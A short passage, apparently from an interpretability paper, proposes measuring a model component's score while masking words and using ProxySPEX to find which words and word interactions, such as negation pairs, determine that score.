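A researcher could connect the two kinds of analysis by recording a component's score instead of a logit. If a component of a behaviour matrix seems to track sentiment, for example, the researcher could hide words in a context, recompute the score each time, and use ProxySPEX to find which words and combinations determine it. A score that only counted positive words would give mostly main effects, while one that took account of negation would also give pairs such as "not" and "good". If the score depended on the parity of many words, ProxySPEX would fail to recover that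 dependence, but the researcher could tell from the poor fit that the component needs a more complicated description.
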